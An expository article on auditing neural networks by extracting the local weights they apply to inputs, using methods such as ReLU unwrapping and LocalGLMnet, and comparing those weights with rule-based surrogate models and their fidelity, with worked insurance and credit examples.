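# Using rule-based models to find which inputs a neural network's weights respond to

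## What it means for a network's weights to respond to an input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into a prediction. Organisations use networks, and other models that are about as hard to interpret, to score people for risk in lending, insurance, medicine and criminal justice. An auditor checking such a score will want to know which facts about a person it depends on, but a trained network does not come with a list of them. One way to identify them is to extract the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and compare them with a second model made of explicit rules. For example, if the weight on a car's age rises and falls with the driver's age, and a simple rule about the driver's age reproduces that pattern, the auditor has some reason to think the rule describes how the network uses the driver's age.

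"Weight" and "respond to an input" are both ambiguous, and how good this reason is depends on what they mean.

### Stored weights and local weights

The numbers that enter a network are its inputs. In motor insurance they might be the age of the car, the age of the driver and the power of the engine. A feedforward network, the basic kind, passes them through layers of small calculating units. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and putting it through an activation function. The units between the inputs and the final output are called hidden units. The strength of each connection between two units is set by a number called a stored weight. Each unit also adds a constant, called the bias. Training adjusts the stored weights and biases until the predictions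 come close to the known outcomes. After training, they stay fixed and are the same for every customer.

The most important activation function for what follows is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) writes it as the sum multiplied by a switch, which is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. So a ReLU unit is either on or off, and when it is off, nothing that enters it affects the output.

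Here is an invented network that scores motor policies from two inputs, both in years. It has two hidden units:

score = 10 + ReLU(vehicle age) + 2 × ReLU(vehicle age − driver's age + 25)

For a 20-year-old driver with an eight-year-old car, the sum in the second unit is 13, so the unit is on and the score is 10 + 8 + 26 = 44. With a nine-year-old car, the score would be 47. For a 50-year-old driver with the eight-year-old car, the sum is −17, so the unit is off and the score is 18. With the nine-year-old car, it would be 19. An extra year of vehicle age therefore adds three points for the younger driver and one point for the older driver, although the stored weights are the same in both calculations.

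The 3 and the 1 are local weights. A local weight is the multiplier that the network as a whole applies to one input at a particular point, and it can change from point to point because hidden units switch on and off. The list of which units are on for a given input is the activation pattern. All inputs that share a pattern also share their local weights, so a ReLU network amounts to a finite collection of ordinary linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) states this as a theorem. (How to calculate the formula for a given region is a separate matter.)

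Stored weights are therefore a poor guide to what an input does. The vehicle age enters both hidden units above with the same stored weight of 1, but its effect triples for some drivers, which can't be seen from that weight alone. A local weight at one point is also an unreliable guide to the local weights at other points. Lim and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs in which the second input has a local weight of 1 in one region, −1 in another, and 0 in a third, where two hidden units are both on and their contributions cancel. An auditor who sampled only from the third region would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the second input.

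### Predictors and effect modifiers

Saying that the insurance network's weights respond to the driver's age can mean that the network multiplies the age by some number and adds the product to the score. This is true for the driver of 20, for whom the second unit is on. While that unit is on, the whole network reduces to 60 + 3 × vehicle age − 2 × driver's age, so the driver's age has a local weight of −2. In this role the driver's age is a predictor, the input that a local weight multiplies.

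But the person might mean that the weight on *vehicle age* drops from 3 to 1 as the driver gets older. In this second role, the driver's age is an effect modifier, an input that changes the size of a local weight. The term comes from statistics, where Hastie and Tibshirani introduced models with changing coefficients in 1993. *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (Berger, Tutz and Schmid, 2017) gives a simple case in which the coefficient on one input, called the predictor, has one value for men and another for women, which makes sex the effect modifier.

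Models of this family have the general form

score = β₀ + β₁(x)·x₁ + β₂(x)·x₂ + …

where x stands for all the inputs together and β₁(x), β₂(x) and so on are coefficient functions. A coefficient function gives the local weight of one input at every possible point. In the model of Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, a neural network supplies all the coefficient functions. Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024), in *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, keep the formula and put sums of small decision trees where the network was. This makes the two models unusually easy to compare, since each has a β₁(x) that one can set beside the other's.

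An input need not be both a predictor and an effect modifier. Zakrisson and Lindholm mention time as an example of an effect modifier that need not be a predictor. The calendar year may change how much a car's age matters without adding anything to the score itself. They also point out that an input whose own coefficient function is zero everywhere can still enter the coefficient functions of other inputs. An auditor who dismissed such an input because its weight was zero would miss everything it does. Richman and Wüthrich propose ranking inputs by the average size of their local weights, but Zakrisson and Lindholm note that this measure also leaves out an input's effect on the weights of others.

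In a plain ReLU network, by contrast, an input whose local weight is zero in every region has no effect on the output. So the meaning of a zero weight depends on the kind of model.

An input can also modify its own weight. In the insurance network, when the driver is 30, the second unit switches on once the car is more than five years old, so vehicle age raises its own weight from 1 to 3. Richman and Wüthrich allow for this. If a coefficient function depends only on the input it multiplies, they interpret that input as having a non-linear effect but no interaction with other inputs. Berger and colleagues define their model so that an input never modifies its own coefficient. This is a difference of convention, but it matters when counting the effect modifiers that two models have in common.

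The predictions also don't always determine which input modifies the other. If a score contains the product of vehicle age and driver's age, one can describe that product as a weight on vehicle age that grows with the driver's age or as a weight on driver's age that grows with the vehicle's age, because both give the same score.

The insurance example is convenient but probably not very realistic. Richman and Wüthrich found that vehicle age and driver's age interact only weakly in a French motor insurance portfolio that actuaries often use for testing. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) does not include them among the eleven pairs it finds to interact stably in the same data.

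### Rules, surrogates and fidelity

A rule-based model consists of explicit conditions that a person can read and check. The conditions come in several forms. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish, among others, plain if-then rules, rules that apply when at least so many conditions out of a list hold, and "oblique" rules, which compare a weighted mixture of several inputs with a threshold. A decision tree is a set of if-then rules that one reaches by answering yes-or-no questions in order, with a result at the end of each branch. Here is a small one for the weight on vehicle age in the invented network:

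- If the driver is younger than 25, the weight is 3.
- If the driver is 25 to 34 and the car is at least eight years old, the weight is 3.
- Otherwise the weight is 1.

This tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate another. Writers often call the original model the teacher, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) does in its definition. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the usual method, using car insurance pricing as its example. One trains the opaque model, runs it on new data, and then fits a readable model to its predictions instead of the real claims.

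Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces what it imitates. The tree above is right about every driver under 25, but it is wrong about a driver of 27 with a three-year-old car, where the network's weight is 3 and the tree's is 1. If an auditor tried 200 policies and the tree gave the network's weight for 190 of them, its fidelity on those policies would be 95%. More branches would reduce the error but never eliminate it, because the true boundary is diagonal. The weight is 3 whenever vehicle age plus 25 exceeds the driver's age, which a single oblique rule can state exactly. The tree's error therefore comes from the kind of rules the auditor allowed, not from the choice of inputs. For a continuous quantity, a common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the original that the surrogate reproduces.

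Fidelity is different from accuracy, which compares predictions with what happened. A surrogate that copies a bad model perfectly has perfect fidelity and is as inaccurate as that model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes fidelity as agreement with a learned model rather than with the process that generated the data. A rule-based model does not have to be a surrogate. One can fit it directly to the real claims, or an expert can write it by hand. Its agreement with the network then means something different, because nobody built it to agree.

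A surrogate can closely match a network's scores without matching its local weights. Suppose the auditor fits a tree to the insurance scores instead of the weights, with one constant score at the end of each branch. With enough branches, the tree's scores can be made as close to the network's as the auditor likes. Yet within each branch the score does not change with vehicle age, so the tree's local weight for vehicle age is zero, while the network's is 1 or 3. This case is extreme, but it shows why high fidelity on predictions is not enough to establish fidelity on weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which deals with open language models that researchers study in place of closed ones, recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis one intends to perform. An audit of weights would therefore involve comparing the surrogate's local weights with the network's.

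### What an auditor is looking for

According to *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a clinician or regulator wants to know three things about a prediction model: what it computes, where it is wrong, and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real. Comparing weights with rules helps mostly with the first and can help with the second. The third requires data about the world, since a network may have learned a pattern from noise, and a faithful surrogate will copy that pattern.

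Sometimes an auditor wants to confirm that a model ignores an input. The Chicago Police Department released arrest data with 16 features behind a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, and stated that the score used only eight of them, which did not include race or sex. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) applied their method to this case in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fit one readable model to the scores and a second of the same type to the real outcomes, then examined where the two differed. For an audit of coefficient functions, the department's statement would mean that the weights on race and sex are zero and that neither feature changes the weight on any other.

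Even if both claims hold, the model may use an input indirectly, through another input that is correlated with it. French insurers, for example, give each driver a bonus-malus level, which starts at 100 and falls with every year without an accident, so a low level takes years to reach. A network that never receives the driver's age has no weights on age, but it can still use this level to separate most beginners from experienced drivers. Conversely, a tree may split on the bonus-malus level when the network uses age, because either split fits the available data about equally well. The auditor's data may also lack an input that the model had. Tan and colleagues propose a test for this. If the missing input also helps to predict the real outcomes, the cases where the readable copy mispredicts the score should tend to be those where the readable model of outcomes mispredicts the outcome.

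A model may also use an input only in some cases, or use it differently in different cases. One of the flaws that Liu and Yang planted in clinical models lowered the predicted risk only for patients who met two or three conditions together. If the conditions were atrial fibrillation and an age of at least 75, the flaw would be equivalent to a lower weight on atrial fibrillation for patients 75 and older. The average weight over all patients might look ordinary. To find the flaw, the auditor has to see that the weight depends on age, and at what age it changes.

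An auditor has to answer three questions to reach findings of this kind. How can local weights be extracted from a network that contains only stored ones? How can they be matched to a rule-based model, input by input, in a way that rules out coincidence? And what does a match prove, given that different sets of weights can produce the same predictions and a correct account of the inputs may reveal nothing about what the hidden units do?

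## Extracting the weights a network applies at a given input

An auditor can get exact local weights from two kinds of network. The first kind is built to calculate a weight for each input as a step toward its prediction. The second kind has only ReLU hidden units, so anyone who has the stored weights can calculate the local ones by multiplying matrices. With most other networks, the auditor has to rely on slopes and approximations.

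### Networks that output their own weights

LocalGLMnet, which Richman and Wüthrich designed for data in table form, starts from the generalised linear model (GLM), a standard tool in insurance pricing. A GLM multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. LocalGLMnet replaces the fixed coefficients with coefficient functions:

g(μ(x)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ(x)·xⱼ

Here μ(x) is the expected outcome, such as the number of claims a driver will make in a year, and Σⱼ sums the products over all the inputs. The link function g sets the scale on which the products add up. A product of 0.1 raises the expected number of claims by about 10.5% if g is the logarithm, or by 0.1 claims if g leaves its argument unchanged. The weights belong to the right-hand side of the formula, which corresponds to the score in the earlier examples.

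LocalGLMnet passes its inputs through an ordinary feedforward network with as many outputs as inputs, which computes the coefficients β₁(x), β₂(x) and so on. A skip connection also carries the raw inputs past the hidden layers to the end, where the network multiplies each of them by its coefficient. To extract the local weights for one customer, an auditor runs the network on that customer's data and reads the coefficients just before this multiplication.

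The coefficients are exactly what the network uses to make its prediction, but training sets no target values for them. It only requires that their products with the inputs add up to a good prediction. Richman and Wüthrich train the network like any other, by stochastic gradient descent, which reduces the error of the final prediction on one small batch of data after another. In an example with eight inputs, they gave the part that produces the coefficients hidden layers of 20, 15 and 10 units. They held back a fifth of the learning data and kept the version of the network with the smallest error on that fifth, because a network that trains for too long starts to fit noise.

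Differentiating the trained network's coefficients is another way to look for effect modifiers. The derivative ∂βⱼ/∂xₖ is the rate at which the weight on input j changes as input k changes. If it is zero for every k, the coefficient is constant and input j has an ordinary linear effect. If it clearly differs from zero for some other input k, k modifies the weight on j. Richman and Wüthrich calculate these derivatives for every case in the data and draw a smooth curve through them to see where in the range of xⱼ the interaction occurs.

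The formula predates LocalGLMnet. Fan and Zhang found the idea of varying coefficients in various textbooks, and credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani with exploring its potential. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) sets out the classical version, in which each coefficient is a smooth function of an effect modifier chosen by the statistician, so one can plot it as a curve. A LocalGLMnet coefficient may depend on every input at once. With eight inputs, no single plot can show that dependence, which is one reason to fit trees to the extracted weights.

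Several other networks use the same formula, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups them under "generalized coefficient attribution". The self-explaining neural network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) is the most similar. Its coefficients can multiply either the raw inputs or "concepts" that the network learns. In a test on handwritten digits, one concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. Concepts make explanations of images shorter, but an auditor must also find out which pixels produce a concept before relating its weight to those pixels.

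Contextual explanation networks take effect modifiers and predictors as separate inputs. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) gives the example of classifying households as poor or not poor from satellite images and survey answers. The network uses the image to generate a linear model, then applies that model to the survey answers. The same answer can therefore have a different weight in a city than in the countryside, and the linear model has no weights for the image. In one variant, the network may only mix linear models from a fixed dictionary, so an auditor can inspect them all. *The Contextual Lasso* (2023) describes a similar but sparse model, in which the context also determines which weights are exactly zero.

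All of this requires the developer's cooperation, since the formula has to be in place before training. An auditor who receives a network trained without it needs another method.

### Unwrapping a ReLU network

An ordinary ReLU network never calculates its local weights, but one can reconstruct them from the stored weights and the activation pattern. Sudjianto and colleagues call this unwrapping in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*.

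Take a network with two hidden layers. Let W₀, W₁ and W₂ be the matrices of stored weights that lead into the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output, and let b₀, b₁ and b₂ be the corresponding biases. The units of the first hidden layer calculate the sums W₀x + b₀. Multiplying these sums by a matrix D₁ has the same effect as ReLU, if D₁ has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The second layer works the same way with its own matrix D₂, so the whole network is

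f(x) = W₂D₂(W₁D₁(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂

As long as the activation pattern stays the same, D₁ and D₂ do not change, and one can multiply out the brackets. What multiplies x is

W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀

The product W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ is a row of local weights, one for each input. The remaining terms, W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀ + W₂D₂b₁ + b₂, form the region's intercept. A deeper network adds more factors to these products.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes another way to compute the same local weights, using paths from the input to the output. For each path that runs only through units that are on, one multiplies the stored weights along the path. The local weight of an input is the sum of these products over all such paths that start from it.

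You don't need to write out the matrices to find the local weights. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and the D matrices contain these same values. So the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input, is identical to the matrix product, as Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *SpecXAI*. Network-training software calculates gradients automatically. The intercept is the output minus the weighted sum of the inputs. For the 20-year-old driver with the eight-year-old car, the score was 44 and the local weights were 3 and −2, so the intercept is 44 − (3 × 8 − 2 × 20) = 60.

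When an input lies exactly on the boundary between two regions, its weights depend on how "on" is defined for a unit. This almost never happens with continuous measurements, but it can easily happen with ages in whole years. For a 33-year-old driver with an eight-year-old car, the sum in the second unit of the insurance network is exactly zero. Sudjianto and colleagues define a unit as on when its sum is zero or more, which gives vehicle age a weight of 3. Other definitions require a positive sum, which gives it a weight of 1. The score is the same either way, but two auditors with different software could record different weights for the same customer.

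### A network with four regions

The following network is small enough to unwrap completely:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The example network has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases. The stored weights into the units are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the stored weights from the units to the output are 1 and −1. With both units on, the local weights are 1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1) = (0, 2). Switching a unit off removes its term from this sum.

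| Units on | Where | Local weights (x₁, x₂) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ is positive and larger in size than x₂ | (0, 2) | f(3, 1) = 2 |
| first only | x₂ is positive and larger in size than x₁ | (1, 1) | f(1, 3) = 4 |
| second only | x₂ is negative and larger in size than x₁ | (−1, 1) | f(1, −3) = −4 |
| neither | x₁ is negative and larger in size than x₂ | (0, 0) | f(−3, 1) = 0 |

The weight on x₁ is zero unless x₂ is larger than x₁ in absolute value, in which case it has the same sign as x₂. The weight therefore depends on both x₂ and x₁ itself. If the data are spread evenly around zero, the average weight on x₁ is zero, which hides the effect of x₁.

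The x₁ column has a zero in the last row because both units are off, and a zero in the first row because both are on and their contributions to the weight on x₁ cancel. The local weights alone do not show this cancellation.

### Other architectures

The same calculation works for many networks that look quite different. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, slides a small grid of stored weights across the image, which can be written as an ordinary matrix with the same weights repeated many times. Druc and colleagues show that pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, and skip connections also preserve local linearity. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) derives the local weights for graph networks, which work on data with connections between items, and treats convolutional and recurrent networks as special cases.

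The method fails when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers together, as the long short-term memory networks used for sequences do. Villani and McBurney show that the formulas in such a network's regions are higher-order instead of linear. For example, if two active units output x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, their product is x₁² − x₂². The slope for x₁ is then 2x₁, which changes with x₁ even though the activation pattern is fixed.

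### How many regions there are

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns. Many of them are impossible, because the conditions for different units contradict each other. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toy network with six hidden units and found 22 regions, compared with a maximum of 64 patterns. The number of regions still grows very quickly. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, cite an upper bound on the order of n^(pL), where n is the width of the widest hidden layer, p the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers.

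*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists every region with its linear formula, for networks whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm traces each unit's on/off condition back to a linear inequality in the original inputs, so each region becomes a rule of the form "if these inequalities hold, use this formula." Preto and Finger warn that the list may be exponentially longer than the description of the network.

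Sudjianto and colleagues avoid the full list by unwrapping only the regions that contain training data. On a house-price data set with 506 cases, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units had 155 such regions. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, a network with four layers of 40 units had 7,423 for only about 7,900 training cases, so nearly every applicant had a different formula with 35 weights. Of these regions, 98% contained either a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome.

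The weights in such a region still describe exactly what the network does there. But one can learn little from them about credit risk, because one applicant's outcome is not enough to estimate 35 slopes. They are also hard to use in an audit, because a list of thousands of formulas is about as opaque as the network.

Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge regions. Their algorithm starts with each region as its own cluster and repeatedly joins clusters that are close together and have similar weights and intercepts. It then merges any cluster with too few cases (fewer than 30, for example) into a large one nearby, and fits a new linear model to the data in each cluster. On the FICO data, a typical run ended with one or two clusters, and the merged model predicted slightly better than the network, which suggests ordinary logistic regression would have been enough. On two artificial data sets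 with curved patterns, a wave and a pair of circles, merging made the predictions noticeably worse.

They also tried the method on mortgage defaults, using a network with 55 inputs and only ten hidden units. The network had 62 regions, which merging reduced to three, corresponding roughly to borrowers of high, middle and low credit quality. For the low-quality group, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. For the high-quality group, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. On test data, the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) rose from 0.832 for the network to 0.839 for the three merged models.

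The merged models are useful to a bank that wants a simpler model, but an auditor should be careful with them. The algorithm fits them to the real outcomes, so their coefficients are no longer the network's local weights. Their higher AUC is evidence that they predict outcomes accurately, but it doesn't measure how closely they match the network. To describe the network, one could keep the merged regions but average the network's own weights within each region, and report how much those weights vary.

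Cheng and colleagues use a different method to get a small number of regions. They first train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the deep one, because a single layer produces far fewer regions. They then group its activation patterns by similarity into a few "regimes", fit a linear model for each regime, and use logistic regression to explain which inputs decide the regime. This separates the two roles of an input, because the logistic regression shows the effect modifiers and the linear models show the weights on the predictors. However, the regimes come from the imitation and the linear models are fitted to the real outcomes, so their weights are even further removed from the original network. In an idealised analysis, Cheng and colleagues also find that more regimes can improve the approximation but make it more likely that a small change in the inputs moves a case to another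 regime.

### Coefficients and slopes

A LocalGLMnet outputs coefficients, which are not the same as the slopes in a network's gradient. Confusing them can make two identical models appear to disagree.

Suppose a score contains the term −x²/4. To write it as a coefficient times x, the coefficient has to be −x/4. The slope is −x/2, which is twice as large. At x = 2, the input contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1 to the score, but a small increase in x lowers the score at a rate of 1 per unit, not 0.5. The reason is that when x increases, its coefficient changes too. For a score f with several inputs, the general relation is

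∂f/∂xₖ = βₖ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ·∂βⱼ(x)/∂xₖ

The first term is the coefficient of input k. The sum collects the effects of input k on all the coefficients, including its own.

Inside a region of a ReLU network, the local weights are constant, so the sum is zero and the slope equals the coefficient. But this holds only because each region has its own intercept. LocalGLMnet has a single β₀ for all cases. The insurance network's intercept is 60 when both units are on and 10 when only the first is. A LocalGLMnet with β₀ = 10 could make the same predictions only if its coefficients add the missing 50 when both units are on. One way is to give the driver's age a coefficient of −2 + 50/age, which is +0.5 for the 20-year-old. The score is still 10 + 3 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 44 and the slope is still −2, but the coefficient now has the opposite sign.

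An auditor who reads this +0.5 as "older drivers get higher scores" would get the direction of the effect wrong. The coefficient times the input is a share of the score, and how the score divides into shares depends on the form of the model, while the slope depends only on the predictions.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola try to remove the discrepancy during training. They argue that a network with unrestricted coefficients is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they add a penalty for the difference between the slopes and the coefficients. When the coefficients multiply raw inputs, this difference is the sum in the formula above. A stronger penalty makes the coefficients easier to interpret but can make the predictions less accurate.

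*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats the same difference as a measure of how unstable the coefficients are. This seems right for a large difference, but a difference of zero does not guarantee stability. In the four-region network, the slopes equal the coefficients inside every region, but the weights jump from (0, 2) to (1, 1) at a boundary.

Contextual explanation networks avoid the problem if the context and the survey answers are separate inputs. Changing one survey answer then doesn't change any of the coefficients, so the slope for that answer, on the scale of the linear model, is its coefficient.

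Gradients can also mislead when the coefficients come from trees. Zakrisson and Lindholm's coefficient functions are step functions, flat except where they jump. If such a function followed −x/4 closely, the model's gradient would be about −x/4 at nearly every point, because it leaves out the jumps, where the other half of the change in the output occurs. A comparison with a LocalGLMnet should therefore use the coefficients of both models. If the network is a plain one and the auditor has only its slopes, the auditor should fit the tree directly to those slopes.

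### Networks with smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These networks have no regions with constant weights. One can still write each unit's output as a multiplier times its input plus a constant, but Druc and colleagues note that the constant is a free choice. For example, a sigmoid unit that receives a 2 outputs 0.88. The multiplier is 0.44 if the constant is 0, and 0.19 if the constant is 0.5, the sigmoid's value at zero. One can also use the curve's slope at 2, which is 0.10, as the multiplier and choose the constant to match. All three describe the unit correctly at 2, but they give the whole network different local weights.

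Druc and colleagues prefer the slope, partly because it is easy to calculate, and consider it a valid representation where the curve is nearly straight. Slopes are probably the best choice for an audit too, since they don't depend on an arbitrary constant. But a slope is exact only at the point where it is calculated, and a smooth network has no boundary to show how far from that point the slope remains a good approximation.

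An alternative is to fit a simple linear model to the network's predictions in a neighbourhood of the input. LIME, a popular method of this kind, generates variations on a case, runs the network on them and fits the linear model to the resulting predictions. As Al-Shedivat and colleagues explain, it gives more weight to variations that resemble the original case, with a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls off. LIME needs no access to the stored weights and works for any model, but its results depend on the size of the neighbourhood.

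In the four-region network, the local weight of x₁ is 1 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Varying x₁ evenly between −1 and 1 and fitting a line to the output also gives a slope of 1. Varying it between −3 and 3 gives a slope of only 0.48, because that range crosses three regions.

When Druc and colleagues compared LIME with gradient-based methods on two image-recognition networks, LIME gave much more importance to the background of the pictures, even though both networks were linear around each image. They suggest that LIME's altered images may have been unlike anything in the training data, or that the other methods may hide the background when they multiply slopes by pixel values.

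Finally, Richman and Wüthrich suggest fitting a LocalGLMnet to the predictions of a plain network. This gives coefficient functions for the whole range of the data instead of a separate line for each case, and it works for smooth networks as well as ReLU networks. However, the coefficients belong to a surrogate, and close agreement between its predictions and the original network's would not show that the coefficients are right. An auditor who can calculate gradients can check them directly by converting them into slopes with the formula above and comparing these, input by input, with the original network's slopes.

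## Building a rule-based model to compare with the weights

An auditor who has extracted a network's local weights needs readable rules to compare them with. The three ways to get them are to fit a tree to the network's outputs, fit a tree to each local weight, or train a rule-based model on the original data, using the same formula as the network. Trees fitted to outputs or weights are surrogates, so a close match is evidence about the network. A model trained on the data is built without using the network. If its weights match the network's, that is mainly evidence about the data, because two methods that learn from the same insurance claims tend to find the same strong patterns.

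### Trees fitted to the network's outputs

Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since 1988, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers. They group the methods by how much of the network each one uses. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and describes its outputs in terms of its inputs. A decompositional method produces rules for every hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but produces rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

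Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, represents a trained network as a decision tree. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass class it as pedagogical in *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees* (2020). They consider methods of this type fast and easy to read, but warn that the rules may not generalize to new data.

CART, the standard algorithm for growing a tree on the network's predictions, tries every threshold on every input and keeps the split that most reduces the variance of the predictions within the two groups. It then repeats this inside each group. CART is greedy, meaning it picks the best split at each step without considering later splits.

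A tree with one constant score per leaf has local weights of zero, so an auditor who wants to compare weights needs a tree with a linear model in each leaf. The SLIM algorithm grows these trees. It fits a linear model on each side of every candidate split and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. In the insurance example, a split on the driver's age could give vehicle age a weight near 3 on one side and near 1 on the other.

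In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for imitating random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 regression data sets. This is encouraging for using SLIM on ReLU networks, which are themselves made of linear pieces. But a forest has no slopes, so the comparison could not test whether SLIM's leaf coefficients are right.

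The rules also depend on which cases the auditor runs through the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that most surrogates only have to agree with the model they imitate on a finite set of cases. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested what happens when the original data are missing. They drew random values within the range of each input, recorded the network's answers, and used a genetic algorithm to find rules that reproduced them. In the worst case, on breast cancer data, the rules' accuracy on ordinary patients fell from 0.899 to 0.824. *NeuroRule* suggests that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that random inputs make the rules imitate it there. In motor insurance, random inputs would include 18-year-olds with decades of accident-free driving.

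Nguyen and colleagues achieve perfect fidelity by converting a ReLU network into a tree that makes the same decisions. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) do this faster and for more types of network in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. Each level of their tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the local weights for one activation pattern. The tree's outputs match the network's to machine precision. They build only the branches that training cases reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes but could need up to 630 gigabytes of memory.

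Such a tree is the list of regions from the previous section in another form. The FICO credit network had 7,423 regions with training data, so its tree would need at least that many leaves. Each condition would also be oblique, combining up to 35 inputs. Monke and colleagues accept that these trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate importance scores instead. An exact tree gives an auditor a good way to check that the weights were extracted correctly, but it does not make them easier to read.

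### The fidelity of recent rule extraction

"Fidelity" can mean a rule-based model's agreement with the network, but authors often use it for agreement with the training data. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the word for this reason. *Bern2Edge* (2026) does measure agreement with a network, and reports a fidelity of 91.8% on data from a gamma-ray telescope. In one of its two set-ups, the rules come from a compressed network trained to imitate a larger one, so an auditor using such a method has to check which of the two networks the rules agree with.

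Other papers report how accurate the rules are instead of how often they agree with the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracted rules with 94% accuracy from a network with 96.3% accuracy. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) fitted a CART tree to a network's predictions on each of two medical data sets and turned the tree's branches into rules. It defines fidelity as the share of cases on which the tree and the network agree, but reports only accuracies.

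The accuracies of the network and the rules limit how often the two can agree. If the network is right on a share a of the cases and the rules are right on a share r of the same cases, they agree on at least a + r − 1 and at most 1 − |a − r| of them.

| Rules | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xDNN(ASP)*, best network | 96.3% | 94% | 90.3% to 97.7% |
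| Alsowail and colleagues, breast cancer, all 14 rules | 94% | 89% | 83% to 95% |
| The same, best 4 rules | 94% | 92% | 86% to 98% |
| The same method, diabetes, best 8 rules | 77% | 73% | 50% to 96% |

Although the diabetes rules are almost as accurate as the network, the two could disagree on as many as half the patients. The true share is probably much lower, but the accuracies alone cannot show that.

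Alsowail and colleagues also removed rules to see how accuracy changed. On the breast cancer data, dropping three of the 14 rules raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92. Someone who wants a good diagnostic tool should drop those three rules. An auditor should be more reluctant to drop them, because rules that reproduce the network's mistakes lower the rule-based model's accuracy but raise its fidelity to the network.

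High agreement can also come from guessing the common answer. Suppose a network flags 5% of drivers as high-risk and a rule flags nobody. They agree on 95% of drivers, although the rule contains no information about the network. The kappa statistic corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and here it would be zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large networks that make predictions from tables, requires agreement beyond chance on individual cases. It also requires that a rule still match the network after parts the rule does not mention are disabled. If the rule describes how the network works, disabling those parts should make little difference.

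Even when the rules' outputs show real agreement with the model's, the rules may use different inputs. In one of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended on two of the 20 inputs through an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions better than the other methods did, but the variables it used had low similarity to those the forest used.

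Another of their simulations had 92 inputs with no effect on the outcome. Several methods produced rules that used none of these noise inputs, but one method, which picks the most typical tree from the forest, returned a tree that used all 92. The rules without noise inputs described the data better, but the forest evidently split on noise. Those rules would therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know what the forest depends on.

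Short rule sets have a similar problem, because they can leave out inputs that the network uses. Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded their rules for agreeing with the network and, in a second experiment, also for being brief. Rewarding brevity cut the average number of conditions from about 39 to 1.5 on one version of the breast cancer data, without lowering the accuracy of 0.947. The network classified all the ordinary test patients in this version correctly, so the rules' accuracy on them is also their fidelity. One or two conditions can mention only a few of the 30 measurements in the data. Some of these measurements, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, are closely related, so a rule that mentions one can agree with a network that uses another.

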